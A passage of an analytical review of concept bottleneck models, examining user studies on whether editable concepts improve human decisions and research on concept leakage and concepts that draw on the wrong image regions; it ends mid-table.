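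Edits seem to work better when the user is the authority on the right answer. Furby cites the study of LACE, the recommender with editable profiles, in which 20 people improved their recommendations by 20–47% by changing concepts. Those concepts described the users' own interests, and the users were the best judges of the recommendations. A clinician, by contrast, can be right about every feature of a mole and still depend on the model to combine them properly.

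### The comparison with standard networks

Neither study included a standard deep network. The blackjack players who saw only recommended moves used the same CBM as the other players, with its concepts hidden. The clinician study had no group with hidden concepts. The abstract's claim about standard networks is therefore based on 52 blackjack players, half of whom saw three concepts and the other half none.

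The researchers also didn't test understanding directly. They never asked anyone to predict what the model would recommend or what an edit would do, and Furby lists this omission as a limitation. The conclusion about interpretability is based on agreement, accuracy, editing patterns, ratings and written comments.

The ratings give little support to the idea that editable concepts make a model more interpretable. On the System Causability Scale, players who saw three concepts from the accurate model rated its explanations 0.78 on average, barely above the 0.74 from players who saw none. With the inaccurate model, the four groups' averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. Players who actually edited concepts gave the lowest average, 0.70. They were less likely than others to say that the explanations were consistent or that most people would learn to understand them quickly. Editing may have confused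 them or shown them that the model was harder to understand than it looked. Players who were already confused may also have been more likely to edit.

The clinicians' average of 0.68 is also hard to interpret because one of them marked most of the statements as neutral and commented, "I am not sure what you mean by 'explanations'". A third of the clinicians questioned the concepts' meaning or usefulness.

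In their discussion of trust, Furby and colleagues also compare players' agreement with the wrong accuracy figures. They say that average agreement, at 77.3%, was lower than the models' accuracy of 99.8% and 96.4%. According to their methods section, those are the shares of concepts the models got right. The shares of correct moves were 98.9% and 81.3%. Players agreed with the inaccurate model 74.6% of the time, which is about seven points below its move accuracy, not the 22 points suggested by the concept figure. By the researchers' own standard, these players trusted the model nearly as much as its accuracy warranted.

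Every significant result in the paper has a p-value between 0.03 and 0.042 on a one-tailed test. None would be significant on a two-tailed test, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. Furby calls the clinicians' results exploratory, and that description would also fit most of the blackjack results.

### The case for better understanding

The researchers based their own argument on how people used the sliders. They counted an edit as correcting an error if the person changed the concept only once and moved it almost all the way to 0 or 1, and they counted every other edit as exploring how the model responds. About half of the clinicians' edits and two-thirds of the players' edits were exploration. The division is rough, since a person who sets a slider to 0.85 may well be correcting an error, but the results suggest that many people were curious about what the concepts did.

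The amount of editing also changed over time. Clinicians made about three edits on their first image and fewer on the next few. Those with heat maps then stopped almost entirely, while the others later edited more again. In blackjack, editing declined when the model had identified the cards correctly, but stayed at around two edits per move when it had misidentified them. Furby and colleagues infer that people explored the model at first, learned how it behaved, and then edited only when they needed to.

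They acknowledge that the novelty may have worn off. Players steadily edited wrong concepts, which is good evidence against this, because bored players would have stopped correcting those too. But a player can see that the model has the total wrong just by looking at the cards. Continuing to fix such errors shows that players were paying attention to the concepts, but not necessarily that they knew how the model gets from the concepts to a move.

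The players' written comments are the best evidence that concepts helped people understand something about the model. Furby counted how many players mentioned a fault in the model and whether they were right. The inaccurate model had trouble with both aces and sevens. Some players identified part of this problem, but nobody identified all of it.

| Players with the inaccurate model | Identified part of the fault |
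|---|---|
| Move only | 2 of 13 |
| Three concepts | 2 of 13 |
| All concepts, with sliders | 7 of 13 |
| All concepts, with sliders and heat maps | 5 of 13 |

That is 12 of the 26 players with sliders, against four of the 26 without. If the sliders and the longer list of concepts made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur only about 3% of the time. The result makes sense because the fault lay in how the model read the cards, and a player can check a displayed total against the hand on the screen. If a standard network misread the same cards, the player would see only strange recommended moves.

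The comments are limited evidence. The survey asked for general remarks about the model, not for faults, so some players may have noticed a fault without mentioning it. Players also didn't need to see concepts to notice one, since a player who saw only recommended moves wrote that "the AI seemed to always assume an ace was 1". One player with sliders found them confusing and didn't see the point of them.

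Seeing three concepts didn't help players find the fault, so the advantage came from the longer list, the sliders or both. The longer list seems the more likely cause, because a misread card can show up there before anyone edits anything. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group that could see all the concepts but not change them. Bogani and colleagues included such a group in their later study.

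## Do editable concepts help people decide better than a bare prediction does?

Editable concepts may help people decide slightly better than a bare prediction does. Bogani and colleagues ran the two largest experiments on the question, with 705 participants in total. People who could see and edit a model's concepts were right two to four percentage points more often than people who saw only its answer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Furby and colleagues had earlier found no clear improvement in decisions among 116 people, but their studies lacked some of the comparison groups needed to explain why.

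### The set-up

Bogani and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the UK through an online platform. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified birds as Savannah sparrows or Le Conte's sparrows. Everyone classified ten items with either no help, only the AI's label, visible concepts or editable concepts. For every participant with AI help, the model was right on eight items and wrong on two. Participants got no feedback, but they knew that the AI could make mistakes and that the five most accurate people in each condition would win £5.

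Each model used six concepts, three pointing to each answer. The screen showed a box for each concept, blue if the model had detected it and grey if it hadn't. In the editable version, clicking a box switched it and updated the model's answer, and clicking it again restored the original score.

The boxes didn't show how strongly the model had detected each concept, so two birds could have identical boxes and different answers. This example uses three concepts with the same invented weights as before.

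| | Striped chest (weight +2.0) | White throat (weight +0.5) | Warm-coloured eyebrow (weight −1.5) | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +1.3 | Savannah |
| Bird B | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.3 | Le Conte's |

Both birds would have three blue boxes. The instructions warned participants that this could happen, but the screen didn't show them why it had. A click also replaced the model's score with a full −1 or +1, however uncertain the original was. The researchers chose simple switches because they expected in-between values to confuse people.

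### What seeing the concepts added

| Correct decisions | No help | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the three didn't differ significantly from each other. The concepts made a clearer difference on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw them classified 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = .047, after correction for multiple comparisons). Judging from the overall figures, both groups accepted about 87% of the model's right answers. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people reject the model's wrong answers without making them reject more of its right ones.

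This is the best evidence in either experiment that showing concepts helps, but it is weak because the p-value is just under the threshold and the model's mistakes came from a pool of only six emails. People with editable concepts saw the same boxes but didn't do significantly better than the label-only group on the model's mistakes (p = 1 after correction). The two concept groups also didn't differ significantly from each other, so the true benefit is probably smaller than 13 points.

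The researchers had also removed senders' addresses and replaced people's and companies' names with placeholders. A suspicious address often reveals a fraud, and the model had no concept for it. Removing addresses made the test of the concepts cleaner, but people reading a real inbox would see the addresses and need the concepts less.

On sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people with no help, and the label-only group didn't. But neither concept group came close to differing significantly from the label-only group (p = 1 for visible concepts and p = .637 for editable ones), so these results don't show that concepts help more than a bare label.

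The sparrow gains also had a different source. The second row below is calculated from the overall results, except for the reported 60%. Rounding could shift the calculated values by four or five points.

| Correct decisions on sparrows | No help | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Model wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

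People who saw concepts followed good advice more often but were no better than the label-only group at catching bad advice. Every group with AI help seems to have done worse than people working alone when the model was wrong, although none of these differences was significant after correction. Concepts that look right can make people more comfortable with an answer, and this mostly helped here because the model was right four times out of five. With a less accurate model, that comfort could lower team accuracy.

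### Does editing add anything to seeing?

The last two groups differed mainly in whether people could click the boxes. Their overall accuracy was the same on emails and one point apart on sparrows.

An experiment with a different kind of editing had much the same result. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches of similar training images. Both versions showed users five training images and the matching patches. In the interactive version, users could also choose which squares of a 7 × 7 grid the model used, then see its new answer. In one example, the model misclassified a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only the body, and classified it correctly when a user added the beak.

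The 18 participants, mostly machine learning graduate students, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the model's original answer, which was right half the time.

| Correct decisions | Fixed explanation | Steerable model |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Model originally right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Model originally wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The differences are tiny, but the experiment had too few people to rule out a change of several points in either direction. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that steering helped little because the birds were already large and central in the photographs. Steering also gave users less control than a CBM does, since they could point to a beak but couldn't tell the model what colour it was.

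Their breakdown of the steerable version shows one way that editing can mislead.

| What happened when users steered the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Right answer stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right answer became wrong | 75.21% |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong answer changed to another wrong one | 62.11% |
| Wrong answer became right | 65.43% |

People seem to have trusted an answer more when it stayed the same after their changes. This helped when the answer was right, but when it was wrong they did little better than chance. A CBM could have the same effect on its users. If a user switches two concepts and the answer doesn't change, those concepts may have small weights, or the model may have misread a third one.

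### The people who edited

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on sparrows). Including them, people averaged about seven clicks over ten emails and about ten clicks over ten sparrows. People mostly left the model's errors alone, but they edited wrong concepts more often than right ones.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly scored concepts that people edited | 22% | 33% |
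| Correctly scored concepts that people edited | 9% | 5% |
| Correct decisions on items with an edit | 82% | 88% |
| Correct decisions on items without an edit | 83% | 79% |

Bogani and colleagues describe both patterns as people intervening mainly on errors. For emails, people did edit wrong concepts at a higher rate than right ones, but most of their edits probably changed concepts that were already right. The email model's precision and recall imply that it got about ten in every 100 concepts wrong on its test data. At that error rate, people would make about two corrections for every eight mistaken edits. The emails in the experiment included more of the model's mistakes, so the real imbalance was probably smaller. The same calculation for sparrows gives about 13 corrections for every three mistaken edits, although it relies on species-wide labels that exaggerate the model's errors.

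The word "mistaken" is also debatable for the emails. Two of the researchers independently labelled the items and agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Someone who switches off "time pressure" may just define it differently.

When the researchers excluded everyone who never edited, accuracy in the editable sparrow group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = .049). The same exclusion didn't produce a significant lead on emails (p = .257). The sparrow result is the main support for the claim that interactive CBMs outperform a bare prediction, but the exclusion seriously weakens it. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, and removing people based on their behavior undid that. Those who edited were probably more motivated, while the label-only group kept its least motivated members because they had nothing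 to edit and so couldn't be identified.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, because excluding non-editors didn't bring a comparable improvement on emails. Their supplementary results weaken that reply, because they show a sizable improvement on both tasks. On emails, the odds of a correct decision were 1.65 times as high with editable concepts as with no help before the exclusion, and 2.04 times as high afterwards, a 24% increase in the ratio. On sparrows, the ratio rose 36%, from 1.98 to 2.69. Motivation could easily explain some of the increase in both cases.

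A fairer estimate includes all participants, whether or not they edited. If the controls help only the people who use them, the one-point gap between the two sparrow groups with concepts comes from the 65% who edited. That is an average of about 1.5 points for each person who edited, which could easily be due to chance.

Most of the improvement after the exclusion came from cases where the model was right, although the researchers attribute it mainly to people resisting the model's errors. Accuracy rose from 89% to 91% when the model was right and from 60% to 65% when it was wrong. But the model was right four times as often as it was wrong, so those cases contributed 1.6 points to the overall improvement and the errors contributed 1.0. Compared with the label-only group, editors did significantly better when the model was right (p = .031) but not when it was wrong (p = 1).

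### Exclusions, photographs and labels

The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 participants in the sparrow experiment (38%), compared with 9% in the email experiment. Of those excluded, 196 had failed an attention check, an instruction hidden in the text to catch people who aren't reading. Among those who failed, 130 had no AI help, 38 saw only the AI's label, 19 saw concepts they couldn't edit, and nine had editable concepts. About 60% of the no-help group failed, compared with about 9% of the group with editable concepts.

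The researchers suspect that people without AI help overlooked the checks because they weren't used to finding text on the screen. Whatever the reason, the checks excluded a much larger share of some groups than of others. If they removed careless people, those left in the no-help and label-only groups were more careful than those in the other groups, which would hide some of the benefit of concepts. If they mostly removed people who had overlooked a line of text, the effect on the results was probably small.

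The exclusions also interfered with random assignment. After the first 400 people, the researchers placed the remaining 151 in whichever groups were short of participants. Analysing only the first 400 gave the same results, which suggests that this placement didn't bias them, but the exclusions still could have.

The choice of photographs favoured the concepts. The researchers used only pictures in which every relevant part of the bird was visible, and checked the concept labels for each by hand. This sensibly avoided asking people about a striped chest on a bird facing away from the camera. But in ordinary use birds sometimes do face away, and the user then can't check the model's score for the chest. The pool was also small. The model got only four of the 20 photographs wrong, so any finding about how people handle its mistakes on sparrows depends on those four.

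The encoder was trained on the labels "buff nape" and "brown crown", but participants saw these concepts named "warm-coloured eyebrow" and "crested head", with a crest defined as a small tuft of feathers. A participant who looked for a tuft was checking for something the encoder hadn't learned to detect. Correcting the box could still move the model's answer toward the correct species, provided the feature in the new name also distinguishes the two species.

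### When concepts might help most

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are most useful when people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts, and actively use the controls. This is plausible. For example, someone who is already sure that an email is a fraud has little reason to study the boxes below it. Participants did feel surer about emails, choosing the highest level of confidence for 25% of emails and 12% of sparrows. The emails therefore seemed easier to them, although unaided accuracy was nearly the same on the two tasks (76% and 73%).

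The results fit these conditions less well than the conclusion suggests. In the full sample, the only significant advantage over label-only support was on the email task, which participants found easier and which had vaguer concepts. The evidence for a benefit on the sparrow task, and for the importance of active use, comes from the comparison that excluded participants who didn't edit any concepts.

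The two tasks also differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered. One used text and the other pictures, and the models made different kinds of errors. On its test data, the email model detected only 7% of the cases labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment, and 24% of requests for a reply. Its answers were still 92.3% accurate because other concepts provided most of the information. A participant could therefore see a grey "attachment interaction" box under an email urging them to open an attachment, with the right answer below it. Researchers would have to vary difficulty and the clarity of the concepts separately, within the same task, to find out which matters more.

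### Better decisions without better understanding

Neither experiment directly tested whether people understood the model. Participants never had to predict its answer or say beforehand what a click would do. The clicks themselves are ambiguous evidence of people exploring how the model worked. The instructions asked participants to correct the boxes when they agreed with the answer but not with the features, and some will have been clicking only for that reason.

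Before starting, the concept groups also received a short lesson in which they read a definition of each feature and learned which answer it suggested. For sparrows, they also saw pictures of the relevant part of the bird and learned, for example, that dark stripes on the chest suggest a Savannah sparrow. The other two groups saw three example photographs of each species but no list of features.

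That lesson could account for much of the small gain on sparrows, since people could use it without looking at the model's scores. To test this, the experiment needed a group that got the label and the list of features but no concept scores. If that group had also reached 82%, the benefit would have come from the list, which developers could show beside a standard network's answer. Neither experiment included a standard network, because the label-only groups used the CBM with its concepts hidden.

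### Confidence and trust

In both experiments, people with editable concepts weren't significantly more confident in their decisions than people who saw only the label. In the sparrow experiment, they were more confident than people with no help (medians of 4 and 3 on a 0–6 scale). In the email experiment, confidence was about the same in all four groups.

Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly either. After the researchers excluded non-editors, responses differed on one of the eight questionnaire statements, with people who had edited concepts less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Their median rating was 3.5 out of 7 on emails and 4 on sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only groups. The researchers suggest that using the concepts may have exposed the model's weaknesses. If so, these people slightly underrated the model, which was right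 on 80% of the items, while unaided novices were right on 73% to 76%. This is weak evidence because it depends on one statement and the same selective exclusion, but the difference appeared in both experiments.

In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, the odds of following a right answer fell by an estimated 28% with each wrong concept among people who could only look at the concepts, but didn't fall among people who could edit them. Perhaps people who corrected a concept and saw the answer stay the same felt able to accept it. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = .042), and neither trend was significant by itself. If the difference holds up, it would be a benefit of editing that is easy to miss in overall accuracy, since it appears only when some of the concepts behind a right answer are wrong.

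### Doctors using named features

The largest study of this kind with professionals found more confidence and trust but almost no gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a model that detects features dermatologists use, such as "grey patterns" or "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion". It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, and an ordinary mole otherwise. The model is close to a CBM with a counting rule as its label predictor, but doctors couldn't edit the features.

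The 116 clinicians each diagnosed 15 pictures in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and in the third also saw the features it had found, outlined on the picture. Accuracy below is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that clinicians identified correctly. The confidence and trust ratings are averages calculated from the published results.

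| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the model's diagnosis (1 to 10) | | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The bare diagnosis raised the doctors' accuracy by six points. Adding the features raised it by less than one more point, which could easily be chance (P = 0.34). Even with the features, the doctors did worse than the model, which scored 81% on its test pictures. The doctors' agreement with the model increased significantly overall (P = 0.009). It also seems to have increased when the model was wrong, though that change wasn't significant (P = 0.126).

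Chanda and colleagues report that confidence rose by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%. Both rises were highly statistically significant, but the average ratings went up by only about a quarter of a point, or 3.5%. The reported figures are probably larger because the researchers averaged the percentage change for each picture. By that method, a change from 2 to 4 counts as a 100% rise, but a change from 4 to 2 counts as only a 50% fall, so random ups and downs produce an apparent increase.

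Doctors trusted a model's melanoma diagnoses somewhat more when its features matched the ones they had chosen in the first round. This can mislead them, because a model that repeats a doctor's own observations will seem trustworthy even when both have missed something.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) got a better result in a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists diagnosing 16 pictures, first with only the model's diagnosis and later with features as well. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013); 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The rise was significant among the 51 who took part by webcam, but not among the 25 tested on site, who improved by 2.3 points (P = 0.31).

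The researchers suggest that the result was better because doctors had only one task, the model was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident about. The features also made doctors look harder. With the features, the average number of points their eyes settled on per picture rose from 14.2 to 16.7 when they agreed with the model, and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed.

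To improve this second model's accuracy, the researchers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, with neither computed from the other. This meant it was no longer a strict CBM, and editing the features would not have changed the diagnosis. The study suggests that named features can help doctors decide, whether or not they explain the model's answer.

Both melanoma studies have a design flaw because doctors always saw the explanations last, with pictures they had already diagnosed. By then, they could have benefited from practice or felt more at ease with the task, even if doctors rarely remember medical images, as Chanda and colleagues argue, citing research on radiologists. Half the participants should have seen the explanations first.

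The two melanoma studies and the two experiments by Bogani and colleagues include four comparisons of how well people decide with visible concepts and with only a prediction. People did better with the concepts in all four, by about one to three points. Only the eye-tracking result was statistically significant, and practice could explain it. Still, four small differences in the same direction make a small benefit more likely than none.

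### What other medical studies measured

Few other medical studies can answer this question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Only six used concepts, while 37 used methods that show which parts of the input mattered most, usually as heat maps. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. In one of the larger concept-based studies, 46 clinicians at six hospitals evaluated explanations of ultrasound scans taken during pregnancy. Clinicians found one type of explanation, which outlined parts of the scan, useful in 72.4% of cases, but that rating doesn't show whether it improved their decisions.

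The review counts 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved decisions, but some of that improvement came from the predictions. In one of those 23 studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the gain from the heat map wasn't significant. As with melanoma, nearly all the improvement came from the prediction.

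Displays that raise trust can also make decisions worse. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases. When the AI displayed high confidence, they trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. When it displayed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer. The study didn't use concepts, but a list of plausible concepts could reassure people much as a high confidence score does.

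According to Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two found that explanations helped, and both used displays designed to make doctors stop and weigh the alternatives. In another, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

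## Do the displayed concepts mean what users take them to mean?

Displayed concepts often match what users take them to mean only loosely. Someone who reads "white throat: 0.62" beside a photograph will probably assume that the model looked at the throat, that the number depends only on how white the throat is, and that the answer follows from this number and the others on the screen. Since 2021, researchers have found accurate concept-based models that violate each of these assumptions. Users usually can't tell when an assumption fails, because the display looks the same either way.

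### Extra information in the scores

Leakage is easiest to see with a concept that ought to be useless. Suppose Savannah and Le Conte's sparrows always have white throats. Knowing that a bird has a white throat then can't help tell the two species apart. But an encoder rarely gives every white throat the same score. It might give Savannahs 0.62 and Le Conte's 0.58 because the shape of the bill slightly affects the score. A label predictor trained on those scores can learn to calculate 100 × score − 60 and predict "Savannah" whenever the result is positive.

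| Bird | Score for white throat | Total | Probability of Savannah | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah | 0.62 | +2 | 88% | Savannah (right) |
| Le Conte's | 0.58 | −2 | 12% | Le Conte's (right) |
| The same Le Conte's, after a user confirms the white throat | 1.00 | +40 | almost 100% | Savannah (wrong) |

Before the edit, the model identifies both birds correctly. It is also right about both throats, since any score above 0.5 counts as "present". The explanation is still misleading, because it gives the throat as the reason for an answer that depends on the bill. The user's edit is accurate, but it makes the answer wrong. A weight of 100 might make users suspicious, but a real model can spread the extra information over dozens of concepts with ordinary weights.

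Two papers from 2021 started the debate about this problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained an encoder to score the remaining images on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value of both was "no" for every image. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

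The encoder had not been trained to tell odd from even, but its scores still carried that information because they reflect how close a picture comes to the boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the score helps to identify the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a "tremor" score may therefore be very useful for predicting Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease are only weakly related in the data.

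They also tested what happens when a concept is missing from the list. They generated data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, where the label was whether at least two were present. A joint model with only two of the three concepts reached an AUC of 0.999, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The best possible AUC using only the true values of those two concepts is 0.875. The model's scores for the two named concepts also contained information about the third, and could predict it with an AUC of about 0.75. The label predictor also made one of the named concepts look more important than it was in the rule that generated the data.

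Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same problem on the knee X-rays. They trained models that each used only one of the ten concepts and compared each model with a predictor given that concept's true value. The table gives the error in the arthritis grade, with the lowest and highest results across the ten concepts.

| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
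|---|---|---|
| CBM, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| CBM, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| CBM, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. A score labelled "bone spurs" must have been mostly an estimate of the grade itself, and a radiologist who read it as a finding about spurs would have been misled. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only method that makes CBMs work as intended. Sequential training looks much safer than joint training here, but its scores still beat the true values at predicting the grade for nine of the ten concepts, which fits the finding that leakage doesn't require joint training.

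### Measuring leakage

Researchers now measure leakage with information theory. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes extra information about the answer from extra information about other concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives this formula for extra information about the answer:

leakage = max(0, [I(score; answer) − I(true value; answer)] / H(answer)).

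H is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing anything, and I is how much of that uncertainty a score or a true value removes. In the white-throat example, with equal numbers of each species, H is one bit. The score removes all of it and the true value removes none, so leakage is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum.

Skirzyński and colleagues calculated this measure for four types of concept-based model on one of their artificial benchmarks. An ordinary CBM scored 0.05, two designs with richer concept representations scored about 0.10, and a fourth scored 0.002. The fourth model's score was low because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model's answer depends on its concepts.

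Debole and colleagues used a different test to compare models trained on human concept labels with models trained on labels from vision-language models. They ranked the concepts from least to most related to the answer. They then trained a simple classifier on the first concept, then the first two, and so on, once with the concepts' true values and once with the model's scores. They defined leakage as the average advantage of using the scores over the true values, scaled to a maximum of 1.

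| Source of the concept labels | Celebrity faces | Birds | Coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Vision-language models (four designs) | 0.42–0.99 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.81 |

On faces, some machine-labelled models leaked about as much as the test can measure, which may explain how they predicted gender so accurately from poor concepts. On birds, the machine-labelled models leaked less than the human-labelled one, but their concepts were also less accurate. A concept score can be wrong about a bird's throat without containing useful information about its species, so concepts need to be tested for accuracy as well as leakage.

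### Evidence from the wrong place

A model can also score a concept correctly without using the relevant part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each concept score in the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs. Independent training didn't help, although it had nearly eliminated leakage on the knee data. But the researchers acknowledged that heat-map methods may be unsuited to this task, so the maps could be wrong.

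Later tests avoided that doubt by changing the pictures. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. When Raman and colleagues masked either relevant or irrelevant parts of the birds, concept accuracy in two types of model changed by at most 3.5 percentage points. When Jeon and colleagues deleted the region a concept refers to, the scores of a machine-labelled CBM kept 87–90% of their value.

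The training labels are probably much of the reason. Most researchers, including those in the 2020 study, give every photograph of a species the same concept labels. An encoder that recognises a Savannah sparrow by its head can get all the labels right, including those for a chest that isn't visible. Saralajew and colleagues compared these shared labels with what annotators had recorded for each photograph, and the two agreed only 82% of the time. An encoder that labelled only what was visible would match the shared labels about 82% of the time, but the 2020 model matched them about 97% of the time, so it must have been filling in what each species usually looks like. The annotators made mistakes too, but agreement rose only to 84% when Saralajew and colleagues kept just the labels that annotators were sure of.

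The same audit estimated how much the concepts can reveal about the species. Classifiers given the annotators' concept labels for each photograph identified 37.5% of the birds, while published CBMs often exceed 70%. The researchers don't treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a model may detect differences of degree that a yes-or-no label omits. When they built encoders that compute each concept score from a small patch of the photograph, the share of birds a classifier could identify from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the additional information had come from elsewhere in the picture.

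However, using small patches didn't ensure that the encoder scored each body part from the right area of the image. When Saralajew and colleagues trained it on species-wide labels, its scores for the body, wings and tail often came from a patch of the head, which is enough to identify many species.

Some people see no harm in this, since a model that uses related features may score concepts more accurately. Radiologists also use the rest of an X-ray to interpret an unclear part. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) argues in response that it blurs the separation between concepts and answers. For users, the practical danger is double counting. Five concepts that all point to Savannah look like five pieces of evidence, but if the encoder scored all five from the head, they are the same piece shown five times. The scores are also most likely to be wrong when features that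 usually occur together don't, such as a narrowed joint without bone spurs, which is when separate scores would be most useful.

### When models learn the right features

Encoders can learn to use the right part of an image if their training data requires it. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained CBMs on pictures of three playing cards, with one concept for each of the 52 cards and a poker hand as the answer. They measured how much of the positive influence on each concept score came from the matching card. This share would be about a third for a network that didn't distinguish between the cards.

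| Training data | Positive influence from the matching card |
|---|---|
| CBM, cards in many combinations | mostly 70–80% |
| CBM, same three cards for every hand of a type | low for most cards |
| Standard network, no concept labels | about 30–40% |

In the second version, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the encoder could detect any one of them from the others. It predicted concepts with 99.99% accuracy on pictures of the same kind, so a developer could not have spotted the problem from that figure. The four of clubs and the four of spades, which appeared in different combinations, were among the few concepts it learned properly.

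Results on chest X-rays were mixed. Furby and colleagues compared the influential pixels with outlines drawn by radiologists, and even for the best concepts, less than 40% of the positive influence fell inside the outlines. The model used different regions for different concepts when each X-ray had its own labels, but much the same region for every concept when all the X-rays in a group shared one fixed set of labels.

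They advise labeling each picture separately, marking only what is visible, and including many combinations of concepts. Developers can create these combinations with playing cards. In medicine, however, diseases cause certain findings to occur together, and a hospital can't collect X-rays of combinations that patients rarely have.

### Answers that bypass the concepts

Even a perfect score for "white throat" explains little if the model's answer relies on other information. Hybrid models allow this by adding unnamed units next to the concepts. In concept embedding models, a popular design, the extra information is harder to see. These models represent each concept by a long list of numbers and use the whole list to produce an answer, but they show the user only a one-number summary. Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct these models' answers from the displayed scores, because the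 lists held information about the species that the scores lacked. The scores also barely changed when the researchers covered the relevant part of the bird.

The linear models that Tapli and colleagues trained on random strings are an extreme case. Terms from Roman law worked about as well. If the concepts had been given plausible names, a user would have seen a sensible explanation for the same predictions.

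A display can also mislead users by omitting concepts that affect the prediction. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) found that an average of 4,238 out of 4,521 concepts affected each ImageNet prediction in a widely used machine-labelled CBM. A screen has room for perhaps five or ten, and the thousands omitted can have a larger combined effect. A user may therefore correct every displayed concept without changing the answer.

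### The case for some leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. They argue that it makes edits unpredictable, as in the white-throat example, and that a model that relies on unstated information isn't reasoning with its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this view leads to models nobody would use. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model limited to the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, so the missing information has to reach the answer some other way.

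The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed part of the model contains everything in the image that helps with the answer and that the concepts don't provide. The second, localisation, is that whatever a concept contributes to the answer stays in the part that a user's edit changes. To encourage both, the developer adds a training term that penalises wrong answers after every concept has been set to its true value. The label predictor then has to learn how correct concept values relate to the answer.

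Espinosa Zarlenga tested this with two models on the bird photographs, using only 22 concepts. One was an independently trained CBM, which should leak very little, and the other was a hybrid with 500 unnamed units, trained with the extra term.

| | CBM with little leakage | Hybrid with 500 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
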